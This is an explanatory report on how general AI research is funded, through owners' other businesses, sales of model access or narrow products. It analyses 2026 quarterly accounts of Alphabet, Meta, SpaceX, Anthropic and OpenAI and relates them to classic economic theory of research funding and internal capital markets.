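# Funding general AI research from another product or from selling the models

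## Who pays for general AI research, and why it may matter

A general model is an AI model that people use for many tasks. The best-known are those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Only a few organisations build the most capable ones, because the work takes highly paid researchers and very large amounts of compute, the computing capacity developers use to study, train and run their models. Most of the spending comes before anyone knows how good the next model will be or how many people will want it, so someone has to cover the cost until then.

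Some organisations that do general AI research are funded by an owner with a profitable business of another kind. Others sell access to their models and raise capital on the promise of future sales, and a few have paid for their research with the profits of one specialised product. People in and around the industry often argue that the source of the money affects which problems a laboratory studies, when it releases a model and how much it spends on preventing harm. Most of these arguments are plausible, although some of the plausible ones contradict each other.

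### Why the cost comes first

Models tend to improve with more training compute and data, but steady improvement takes exponential growth in compute. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) studied 41 models that were each among the ten most compute-intensive when released. They found that the cost of the final training run had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), and projected that the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

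Those figures understate the money a developer needs at the outset because, of the chips' price, they include only the value lost during the training run. On the paper's assumptions, a chip still holds about 72% of its value a year after purchase, and its owner can use it for other work once training ends, but someone has to buy it first. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, Cottier and colleagues estimate the training run's share of hardware and energy costs at $40 million and the cost of acquiring the hardware at $800 million. A laboratory can rent chips instead, but then a cloud company has to buy them and needs some reason to expect rental income.

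*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared OpenAI in 2024 with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their compute spending when they listed their shares. At all three, the final training runs of released models took less than a quarter of the money spent on research compute, and at OpenAI about a tenth. The rest went to work such as small-scale experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. The sample is small and the estimates have wide margins of error, though the pattern held across companies of very different sizes. If it holds generally, whoever funds a laboratory pays mostly for exploration, and a rival who learns what worked may be able to repeat it for much less.

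Developers must also decide how much compute to buy well before they know the demand, because a data centre takes "a year or two" to build or reserve, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He gave an example with invented numbers. A model that cost $1 billion to train last year brings in $4 billion this year and costs $1 billion to run, for a gain of $2 billion over its life. But the company also spends $10 billion this year training the successor, so it spends $7 billion more this year than it takes in.

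### Three routes

A parent-funded laboratory is an AI laboratory whose owner covers most of its costs from another business, such as search, advertising, cloud computing, satellites or vehicles. The clearest example is Google DeepMind, the laboratory inside Google that develops Gemini. Economists call this a cross-subsidy, meaning that the profit from one business covers the costs of another under the same owner. The laboratory doesn't need to find its own customers or investors, but it depends on the owner's willingness to keep paying.

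Some companies, such as Anthropic, mainly sell access to their own general models. For these companies, customer demand directly affects the research budget. In another of Amodei's invented examples on the Dwarkesh Podcast, a company spends $100 billion a year on compute. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half for research, which leaves a profit of $50 billion. If demand is lower than the company expected, the spare chips go to research and profit shrinks or disappears. If demand is higher, profit rises and research gets less. In this account, the company chooses how much compute to buy, but demand largely determines how much of it goes to research.

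A narrow application is a product that does one kind of job and whose profit pays for more general research. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek is the clearest recent case. Until its first outside funding round in June 2026, all its funding came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models and that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded, as Dina reported in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (2026). Because High-Flyer is another business of the same founder, this route differs from funding by a large owner partly in scale. It also differs in practice because a search or cloud company has many products that can use a general model, while a trading fund has hardly any.

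Outside investors can cover the gap between spending and income on any of these routes, but they expect income later. Amodei said that no developer devotes all its compute to training because, without revenue, developers "couldn't raise money, they couldn't do compute deals". The expected income can be far off. In 2019 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told an audience that the company had "no idea how we may one day generate revenue" and had made investors a "soft promise" to build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return. *AI Generated Business* (Merchant, 2024) connects investors' willingness to accept such terms with a decade of very low interest rates. By 2025 the need for money had become much more pressing. Axios' *Google, the sleeping AI giant, awakens* contrasted Google, whose profitable business supports its AI work, with OpenAI, which must constantly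 raise new capital.

### What the source of the money could change

Arguments about how funding affects the choice of research problems usually start with how patient the funder can be. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of the DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, credits Google's cash with letting scientists do "blue sky research" without worrying as much about revenue. The common objection is that an owner eventually wants the research to serve its own products. Defenders of selling models reply that paying customers show developers which abilities are useful and where the models fail. Critics think that research no customer would pay for gets neglected. OpenAI conceded something similar in 2019, in a passage Merchant quotes, when it wrote that building a product to cover its costs "would mean changing our focus".

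Funding research from a narrow application may leave researchers freer than relying on a rich owner or selling the models, because they are not working on the product that brings in the money. However, its profits may not cover large experiments, which would limit the laboratory to research it can afford. This limit may have some benefit. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that laboratories short of compute have reason to try risky methods that save it, while those with the largest training runs may keep to methods they trust, because a failure costs them many times more. If so, a laboratory with a rich owner and a successful seller of models would have the same reason for caution, and the size of the budget would matter more than its source.

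An argument for having an owner is again that the laboratory does not have to rush its releases. Hassabis told Axios that his laboratory felt no "immediate pressure" to make "knee-jerk decisions", but he was speaking for his own employer and answering a question about advertising and other ways of earning money. The argument against is that an established company may hold back a useful product. According to Merchant, Google did not release a chatbot like ChatGPT partly because it feared public anxiety and bad press. That decision may look timid to a critic of large owners but prudent to someone worried about the technology.

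Supporters of companies that sell their models say that releasing early lets them learn from real use, while critics say that they release models before the models are ready. Epoch AI gives a possible example in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, which says that OpenAI could have put more time and compute into GPT-5 but probably chose not to because of "strong market pressures". Epoch AI is inferring this motive from outside the company, and OpenAI may have had other reasons.

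A developer that releases a model can keep it on its own computers and charge for access, or publish its parameters, called open weights, so that others can download and run it. A laboratory funded by a narrow application can afford to give its models away, as DeepSeek did with R1, but it then earns little from them to fund the next one, and nobody can recall the weights once others have copied them. Funding does not fully determine how a developer releases its models, however. Epoch AI describes how Meta, which pays for its AI work from another business, argued publicly for open models in 2024 and later backed away from them, while the Chinese search company Baidu moved from closed models to open ones after DeepSeek's success.

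Safety investment covers the staff, compute and testing that a developer devotes to preventing harm from its models, and the delays it accepts to do so. Developers describe the possible harm in extreme terms. For example, Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). A rich owner can absorb the cost of a long test or a cancelled release, and has a reputation in other markets to protect. But its safety staff answer to executives whose first concern may be another product.

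Companies that sell models have a commercial reason to be careful, since business customers avoid a supplier whose product harms them, but they also have a reason to rush. Amodei has said that Anthropic is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", that its safety work makes things harder still, and that if the company stayed on the sidelines, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, treats the remarks as an admission. They are also partly advertising, because Amodei added that Anthropic does more on safety than its competitors. A laboratory funded by a narrow application has no customers waiting for its general models, which removes one reason to cut a test short. But it may also have little money for work that does not make the model more capable, and no customers to ask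 for that work.

### Why cause is hard to establish

Even if companies that sell their models turned out to release them sooner and spend less on safety than laboratories funded by a parent company, the funding might not be the cause.

The small number of laboratories makes it hard to isolate the effect of funding. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates how much compute the top developers use, covers five. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell models, while Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI have owners with other large businesses. If the five were ranked at random, the two model sellers would take the bottom two places one time in ten, so even a perfect split between the groups would be weak evidence. The sample also includes no laboratory funded mainly by a narrow application. Adding Chinese laboratories would enlarge it, but many of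 them work with around a tenth of the compute, partly because of American export controls. The comparison would then mix the effect of funding with the effects of country and scale.

Founders also choose their funding with aims already in mind. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic partly because they thought OpenAI gave too little attention to safety; Merchant adds that Amodei reportedly had concerns about OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. Anthropic's legal form reflects those aims. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before first selling shares to the American public, describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the directors. If Anthropic spends heavily on safety, the reason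 may be its founders' aims rather than its selling of models, which could even reduce that spending.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang, kept his aims when the company's funding changed. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang put in the largest share of its first outside round himself, which would keep him in control. An unnamed source told Jiang that Liang had assured investors that DeepSeek's only goal was to make its models more intelligent. DeepMind's founders were less settled in their choice of funding. Hassabis sold the laboratory to Google, but Axios recounts from Mallaby's book that he and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman later recruited the investor Reid Hoffman to back a plan to make it independent again, and that their lawyers and bankers spent three years trying to persuade Google to let it go. A researcher who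 attributes DeepMind's record to Google's money has to take into account that the founders who sought that money later tried to leave.

Laboratories also change how they fund their research. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that described its research as "free from financial obligations", and it now sells models. DeepSeek took a second round of outside money in October 2026, this time with state-backed institutions among the investors, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. Some companies combine sources of funding. SpaceX, which owns data centres for its own AI work, now rents some of that capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. Staff and habits can outlast the funding that first paid for them, so a laboratory's past funding may still affect how it behaves.

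Competition changed for everyone after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Google declared an internal "code red" and rushed out a rival product, although it still had its profits from search. Three years later, Google's Gemini prompted a "code red" at OpenAI. Competition can evidently make a laboratory hurry, however it is funded. A simple comparison of one laboratory before and after a change in funding would therefore count the effects of competition as effects of funding.

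A good comparison would start from a change in funding that the laboratory did not choose, such as a fall in its owner's advertising income during a recession. It would measure how the laboratory's behaviour changed, then subtract the change over the same months at a similar laboratory whose funding did not change. This removes the effect of anything that affected both equally, but not of a shock that hit one harder, such as ChatGPT, which threatened a search company in a way that it did not threaten a hedge fund. The researcher would also want several such cases, and measures fixed in advance, such as the share of papers on a given subject, the number of days between the end of training and release, or the share of compute used for safety work.

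Much of the data on this is not public. Companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute, and the gaps are larger for laboratories funded by a parent company. Epoch AI gives wide ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta because outsiders cannot tell how much of each owner's capacity goes to the AI laboratory and how much to cloud customers or other products. A publicly listed company that sells models has to publish accounts that mostly cover its AI business, whereas a parent company can report its laboratory's costs together with its other costs.

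## Company accounts in 2026

Company accounts show whether a business earned enough to pay for its own spending and, if it didn't, who supplied the rest. The latest accounts cover July to September 2026. They report operating income, which is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before tax, interest and gains or losses on investments. Readers can also use them to calculate free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure (money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips).

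A company can report a large profit and still run short of cash. When it buys a chip, it pays at once, but its accounts spread the cost, as depreciation, over the years it expects to use the chip. In the third quarter Alphabet, which owns Google, spent six times as much on property and equipment as it recorded in depreciation. Its profit is therefore a poor guide to whether it can pay for its AI spending out of current income.

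### Owners with another business

Google Services, the division that contains Search and YouTube, had operating income of $39.2 billion in the quarter, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI services to businesses, earned another $11.1 billion, about three times as much as a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Their combined operating income of $50.3 billion was slightly less than Alphabet's capital expenditure of $51.4 billion. Cash from operations was $42.3 billion, so free cash flow was negative for the second quarter in a row. Alphabet covered the shortfall by borrowing $28.7 billion through new notes and selling $12.4 billion of new shares.

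Much of Alphabet's cash shortfall for the quarter came from working capital, the cash tied up in items such as unsold stock and unpaid customer bills. Working capital absorbed $17.4 billion, whereas a year earlier it had released $3.8 billion. If it had released that amount again, cash from operations would have exceeded capital expenditure by about $12 billion. But some of the change may reflect AI spending, because Alphabet now sells complete systems built on its own AI chips, and its inventory rose from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months. Capital expenditure also exceeded cash from operations over those nine months, by $132.0 billion to $127.1 billion.

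Alphabet's current cash no longer covers its capital spending. Lenders and new shareholders now provide part of the money for new data centres, so the common view that search profits fund Google's AI work is incomplete. Rijo calculates that Alphabet would need to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the last quarter to meet its plan for 2026. Alphabet is still in a far stronger position than a company that loses money on its operations, because it could close the gap by building more slowly.

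Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, depends more heavily on one business. Advertising supplied $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion in revenue, while capital expenditure was $34.9 billion (EconoTimes, *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth*, 2026). Free cash flow was -$2.1 billion, and Meta expected capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion for the whole year (EconoTimes, *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains*, 2026). Operating income fell by 37% to $13.0 billion (Meta, 2026). AI spending was one reason, but *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) also points to settlements that cost Meta billions.

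SpaceX is harder to classify. It launches rockets, runs the satellite internet service Starlink and owns xAI, the Grok developer it acquired from Elon Musk. Its AI segment had revenue of $7.6 billion and capital expenditure of $16.4 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). The segment that contains Starlink had operating income of $2.4 billion, though SpaceX does not report Starlink's profit separately. Even if all of that income had gone to AI, it would have paid for only about a seventh of the AI segment's capital expenditure.

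SpaceX disclosed that an unnamed "Customer B" supplied 34.5% of its revenue in the quarter, and Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, a competitor, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*. SpaceX's total revenue was $14.6 billion, so Anthropic paid it about $5.0 billion, almost as much as the $5.2 billion earned by the segment that contains Starlink. Anthropic's payments made up two-thirds of the AI segment's revenue. The remaining third included compute leased to Google, income from Grok and the coding tool Cursor, and $538 million of advertising, so at least two-thirds of the segment's revenue came from leasing compute to other developers.

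These leases helped SpaceX to its first operating profit as a public company, $2.8 billion (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*), but they fall far short of paying for what it is building. SpaceX expected capital expenditure of $35 billion to $40 billion in the last quarter of the year, about double the $19.6 billion of the third (Boucher, 2026, *SpaceX Q3 2026*). Outside investors supply much of the difference. SpaceX raised $85.7 billion by selling shares to the public in June, and its quarterly filing lists $51.3 billion of cash at the end of September (SpaceX, 2026, *Form 10-Q*). That cash alone would cover less than two quarters of capital expenditure at the planned rate.

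Starlink may still help fund AI by making lenders more willing to lend to SpaceX. Musk, who has an obvious interest in the argument, has argued that debt markets are almost closed to companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres, and that Starlink and rocket launches set SpaceX apart. If he is right, a parent company's other businesses can help it borrow for its AI laboratory even when their profits cover only a small part of the cost.

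### Companies that sell models

Anthropic's revenue nearly covered its operating costs. Revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to the company's amended prospectus (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). For the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

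Anthropic attributes the latest loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term contracts, at a much higher price than it pays under its long-term ones. It also recorded a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme. In Amodei's example, unexpected demand left less compute for research, but in practice Anthropic could get more compute at short notice and accept a lower profit. The loss figure does not separate the extra compute used to serve customers from the extra compute used for research.

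Excluding the donation charge and the cost of paying staff in shares, Anthropic's profit fell from 19% of revenue in the second quarter to 15% in the third, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. In dollars, profit rose from roughly $2.2 billion to roughly $2.5 billion. Companies choose what to leave out of an adjusted profit, and paying staff in shares is a real cost to existing shareholders because it leaves them owning a smaller part of the company. Price competition may also be starting to affect income. Anthropic said that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts had reduced revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million.

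The net loss is much larger but is a much less useful measure of the business. It was $80.7 billion for the first half and $23.3 billion for the third quarter. Most of the third-quarter loss came from a rise in the value of Anthropic's convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If a company borrows $1 billion through such a note and the shares the lender could take instead come to be worth $5 billion, the company may record a $4 billion loss without paying anyone. The same cause probably explains most of the first-half loss, since the operating loss was less than 1% of it. Treating the net loss as research spending would be an error of tens of billions of dollars.

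Investors have given Anthropic a large reserve. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion available in cash, short-term investments and an unused credit line. In November it raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public for the first time, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) reports that the price valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion. Nearly all the money was for Anthropic, because existing shareholders were selling less than 3% of the shares on offer under the terms it filed the day before setting the price.

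OpenAI relies on investors for its daily costs as well. It is privately held, so its figures come from investor documents and people who have seen them. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that revenue rose by nearly half. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, puts the adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter. The loss grew because costs rose by about $4 billion and revenue by about $3.3 billion, though it fell from 150% of revenue to 109%. The adjusted figure excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares. Including it would bring the loss to $13.5 billion.

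OpenAI also gives investors a less dependable figure, annualised revenue, which projects sales from a short recent period over a full year. The result depends on the period and on what the company counts as a sale. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the figure at about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Four times its third-quarter revenue would be $40 billion.

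### AI spending compared with income

The table compares each company's spending with the income meant to cover it. Spending means capital expenditure for the owners and all operating costs for the companies that sell models, which rent much of their compute.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating income | Spending | Income meant to cover it | Spending per dollar of that income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
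| Alphabet | $127.6bn | $40.6bn | $51.4bn, whole group | $39.2bn, operating income of Google Services | $1.31 |
| Meta | $64.6bn | $13.0bn | $34.9bn, whole group | $13.0bn, operating income of whole group | $2.69 |
| SpaceX | $14.6bn | $2.8bn | $16.4bn, AI segment | $2.4bn, operating income of the segment with Starlink | $6.95 |
| Anthropic | $17.0bn | –$0.6bn | $17.5bn, all operating costs | $17.0bn, revenue | $1.03 |
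| OpenAI | $10.0bn | –$10.9bn, before pay in shares | $20.9bn, operating costs before pay in shares | $10.0bn, revenue | $2.09 |

Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on long-lived assets and Google Services earned $39.2 billion, a ratio of 1.31. Adding Google Cloud's income to that of Google Services lowers the ratio to 1.02. Meta's ratio of 2.69 would be lower without the settlements, which reduced its operating income. SpaceX's ratio hardly changes if it is calculated from the whole company's capital expenditure and operating income instead of those of the two segments.

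Comparing spending with cash from operations gives a different order. Alphabet spent $1.21 for each dollar of that cash and Meta only $1.06, because Meta's operations generated about $32.8 billion in cash, much more than its operating income. Which company looks more stretched depends on the measure, and a ranking on either measure would be fragile.

Anthropic's ratio of 1.03 and OpenAI's of 2.09 are not directly comparable with Alphabet's. Alphabet will use the chips it bought in the third quarter for years, whereas Anthropic can no longer use the compute it rented for the quarter. Alphabet could cut its ratio sharply by postponing a few data centres, but OpenAI would have to cut its current operating costs or sell much more.

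Anthropic spent about 85 cents for each dollar of revenue and OpenAI spent $2.09, excluding pay in shares at both companies and Anthropic's donation charge. Compute from short-term contracts alone cost Anthropic 29 cents per dollar of revenue, and its total compute cost must have been higher. Anthropic could in principle cover its running costs from sales, while OpenAI needs new capital each quarter. Arguments about how selling models affects a laboratory need to account for this difference, because a company that must soon raise more money from investors may feel more pressure to release something than one that can wait.

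### How much compute Anthropic has promised to buy

Press reports give different totals for Anthropic's compute commitments for several reasons, the simplest being the date. The prospectus of 26 October listed a $114.5 billion commitment to Google's cloud and left the overall total blank. The first amendment, a week later, raised the Google figure to about $121.3 billion and gave a total of about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. That total covers purchase commitments and leases that Anthropic had signed by 30 September as well as those it signed afterwards. Articles that use the first version or count only one supplier will give a much smaller figure. The total already includes the Google contract, so adding the two would count it twice.

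Anthropic's contract with SpaceX has changed more than any other. In June it cost $1.25 billion a month, but by October there were two agreements worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). If both ran until 2029, Anthropic would pay up to $120.5 billion, according to *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3* (杨, 2026). In September, the Chinese news site that published this article had reported a maximum of $84.5 billion.

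Anthropic could pay far less than that maximum, because it can end both agreements early. It can give 90 days' notice on one from January 2027 and on the other from March, which would end them in early April and at the end of May. Even at the full $3.1 billion a month, the six months from December to May would cost $18.6 billion, less than a sixth of the headline figure. Readers cannot tell from the published total of $895.4 billion alone how much Anthropic could avoid paying by ending the agreements early.

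Even so, the commitments are very large for a company of Anthropic's size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would need about 13 years of revenue to pay $895.4 billion. Rijo says the payments are spread over about two decades, and Anthropic expects the long-term contracts to replace more expensive compute. But the company still depends on growth to meet them. If sales stopped rising, the payments would leave less money for research, safety work and the rest of the budget, whereas Alphabet could cancel future building and still have its advertising business.

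### How the companies fund one another

Part of the income that supports Gemini and Grok comes from sales of Claude, a competing model. Anthropic uses revenue from Claude to rent compute from SpaceX, which spends the rent on data centres and on developing Grok. Anthropic also buys compute from Google, whose parent company funds Google DeepMind. Anthropic's $121.3 billion commitment to Google equals about a year of Google Cloud's revenue at the current rate, although Anthropic will spread the payments over a longer period.

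Some compute suppliers also own shares in the developers they supply. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares, held mainly by "strategic business partners", that carries no votes except where the law requires them. A supplier can still have influence without votes, because a developer cannot easily replace a very large amount of compute.

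Shareholdings also make an owner's profit harder to interpret. Alphabet recorded a loss of $8.7 billion on its investments in other companies' shares in the third quarter, after a gain of $10.7 billion a year earlier. This swing accounts for most of the fall in its net income, and neither figure measures how well search advertising funded AI research. If a rival in which Alphabet owns shares becomes more valuable, Alphabet can report a gain even while that rival takes customers from Gemini.

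SpaceX has gone furthest in renting compute to other developers. A further lease, to a customer SpaceX did not name, was due to bring in $1.11 billion a month from 1 December, according to The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026). At full delivery, this lease and Anthropic's two agreements would bring in about $12.6 billion a quarter before running costs, roughly a third of the capital expenditure SpaceX planned for the last quarter of 2026. SpaceX also held talks over the summer about leasing capacity to Microsoft, according to The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*.

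This income depends on a few contracts. In the third quarter, Anthropic supplied about twice as much of SpaceX's revenue as the next-largest customer, probably a group of US government agencies. If Anthropic left in 2027, SpaceX would have to find another customer for the chips, use them for Grok or accept a loss on them. Anthropic also risks losing the compute, because SpaceX, which is a competitor, can give notice too.

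Companies' sources of funding are still changing. OpenAI, which sells models, began showing advertisements in its chatbot in February and said in August that they were on course to bring in $1 billion a year. It is therefore starting to earn, on a small scale, the kind of income that companies with another product have. SpaceX says it is evaluating a possible combination with Tesla, Musk's electric car company, among other plans. That would add vehicles to the satellites and compute leases among the businesses behind Grok.

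### What the accounts leave out

None of the owners' figures above is the cost of a laboratory. SpaceX's AI segment combines Grok with compute leases, Cursor and advertising. At Alphabet, Google Services and Google Cloud together had operating income of $50.3 billion, but the whole group had $40.6 billion, because activities and costs outside those two divisions reduced it by about $9.7 billion. Some of Google DeepMind's costs may be in that $9.7 billion and some in the two divisions, which use its models, so the difference is not the laboratory's budget or a reliable upper limit on it.

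Shared data centres make both a laboratory's compute and its share of capital expenditure hard to estimate. Alphabet's $51.4 billion in capital expenditure is far more than it spent on general AI research, but counting only the chips that researchers used would leave out the value of an owner whose other products can use the equipment after the researchers have finished with it.

Contracts between companies are not always public. SpaceX argued in June that it did not need to publish its agreements with Anthropic because they could be ended with 90 days' notice. Outsiders learned the longer terms only when Anthropic filed its prospectus in October. A sale between two companies still produces a price, which one of them may have to report.

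When a laboratory uses its owner's compute, the owner sets the price. Suppose a group spends $10 billion a year to run data centres for its laboratory and could rent the same capacity to outside customers for $15 billion. If the group charges the laboratory at cost, the laboratory appears to cost $10 billion. At the market price, it appears to cost $15 billion, and the cloud division appears to earn $5 billion more. The group's total profit is the same in both cases. The laboratory's real cost to its owner is the $15 billion of rent that the group gives up, which the accounts do not record.

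## Economic theory of research paid for by an owner or by customers

An owner that gives its laboratory computing power it could have rented to others must expect something in return. Economists have studied such choices since the late 1950s, usually with chemical companies or conglomerates in mind. Their arguments concern who gains from basic research, how a head office divides money, when an established firm launches a new product, and how much care the firm takes. Some of their assumptions don't fit general AI well.

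### Who gains from basic research

Basic research has no specific application in view. Richard Nelson argued in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) that nobody can predict where its results will be useful, so a firm with many kinds of product is more likely to have a use for them. Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde (2019), in *Back to Basics*, quote his remark that a firm with "a broad technological base" can expect useful results "whatever direction the path of research may take". His example was the chemical company Du Pont, where Wallace Carothers's work on a class of polymers led to nylon. Du Pont had no product in view when the work began, but it expected almost any breakthrough in chemistry to be of some value to the company.

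The argument depends on appropriability, the share of a discovery's value that the firm paying for it can keep. Suppose a project costs 12 and its result would be worth 5 in each of four industries. The total value of 20 justifies the cost, but a firm in only one of those industries would gain 5 and would not pay for the project. A firm in three of them would gain 15 and would pay. By this argument, Google has more reason than a company with one product to study questions whose use is unclear, because the answer might improve search, advertising, cloud computing or Gemini. Akcigit and colleagues found that French firms that operate in more industries spend a larger share of their research money on basic work.

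Nelson's argument depends on the assumption that a firm cannot easily sell a discovery to industries in which it does not operate. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why such sales are difficult. A buyer cannot judge the value of information before seeing it, and has no need to pay after seeing it. Buyers can also reproduce the information at little cost, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Arrow concluded that basic research is especially unlikely to be profitable because its results are used mainly in further research.

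A company that sells a general model avoids part of this difficulty. Customers in many industries pay to use the model without learning how the developer trained it, so a company with one product can earn money in more industries than any conglomerate operates in. If a discovery improves the model, Anthropic may be able to keep nearly as much of the value as Google can. Google still has the advantage when a discovery has other uses, such as a better way to run data centres or rank advertisements. Neither company can fully stop rivals from learning which methods worked.

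DeepSeek is the hardest case for Nelson's argument, which assumes that the owner seeks profit. DeepSeek's owner, a hedge fund, has few uses for a general model, and the company gave away the weights of R1, so an owner interested only in profit would probably not have paid for the work. Arrow allowed for such cases, because he thought that motives other than money mattered to both researchers and the private individuals who support them.

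Nelson revised part of his argument in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* (2006). He wrote that in 1959 he had still partly believed that basic researchers work with little thought of practical uses, but his study of the transistor persuaded him otherwise. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories had built an amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted, and the puzzle led Shockley to new theory and a Nobel Prize. Nelson came to think that much basic research begins with puzzles about how a technology works, and he counted computer science among the fields where this happens. If he is right, customers who discover where a model fails may be giving its developer good research questions, but the developer still has to let its researchers pursue them after the fault is fixed.

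Arrow's second reason to expect more research from large firms is that they can bear its risks. No insurer will cover research, because insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. A large corporation can act as its own insurer by running many projects, "each small in scale compared with the net revenue of the corporation". Spending on general AI no longer easily meets that condition, even at a company as large as Alphabet. A laboratory that can count on its owner to rescue it also has less reason to avoid failure, as it would with outside insurance.

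Investors in a company that sells models can also spread their risk by holding small stakes in many companies. Arrow thought this weakens incentives too, because the managers no longer receive the full reward for their decisions. Funding from an owner and funding from investors therefore differ less in this respect than defenders of large owners suggest.

### How head office divides the money

An owner that would gain from AI research still has to choose it over other projects. In an internal capital market, head office collects its divisions' profits and decides which divisions may spend them. In *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, Stein (1997) argued that this can create value because head office, unlike a bank, has the right to move money from one project to another. Brusco and Panunzi (2005) quote his summary that "headquarters' job is to pick winners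 and losers in this competition".

Suppose two divisions have 10 each and neither can borrow. One can turn its 10 into 11. The other has an experiment that costs 20 and would return 40, but it can do nothing useful with 10. As separate companies, they end with 21 between them. Under a head office that gives all the money to the experiment, they end with 40 without raising outside money.

Scharfstein and Stein (2000) explain in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* that this view assumes chief executives may want to run a company that is larger than it should be, but at any given size would rather run a more valuable one, so they move money to where it earns most. On this view, an owner funds its AI laboratory generously while AI looks like the best use of the money and cuts the funding when something else looks better. The laboratory's funding is therefore less secure than the patient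 funding that defenders of large owners describe.

Head office also has to recognise the projects that will succeed, which is difficult in research. Arrow pointed out that people have little basis for ranking the options early in a line of inquiry, and that it is better to begin with a wide variety and drop the less promising ones as results come in. Stein found that internal capital markets may work better when head office oversees a small and focused set of projects. A company with search, phones, cloud computing and self-driving cars hardly fits that description. A laboratory trying to build general AI could also easily be a pet project, meaning one that gives the chief executive far more personal satisfaction than its value to the company would justify.

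Scharfstein and Stein reached a gloomier conclusion by adding the managers of the divisions. Their analysis has two periods. In the first, each manager divides working time between running the division and improving their own job prospects, for example by attending industry conferences and accepting speaking engagements. In the second, the manager can leave, and the chief executive has to offer enough to prevent it:

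w + γθk(I) ≥ g(r)

On the left, w is cash pay, θ is the division's productivity, I is new investment in the division, and k(I) is the output from that investment before adjusting for productivity. γ is the small share of the division's output that the manager enjoys as status and perks. On the right, r is the time the manager spent on job prospects, and g(r) is the value of the job they could now get elsewhere.

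Managers of weak divisions, where θ is low, lose little by neglecting their work, so they spend more time improving their prospects elsewhere and become more expensive to keep. The chief executive can satisfy them with cash or a bigger investment budget. Outside investors would prefer cash, but the chief executive gives up less personally by using the investment budget. Strong divisions therefore subsidise weak ones. Scharfstein and Stein found that the waste is likely to be greatest when the divisions differ greatly in strength and the chief executive's own rewards depend little on results.

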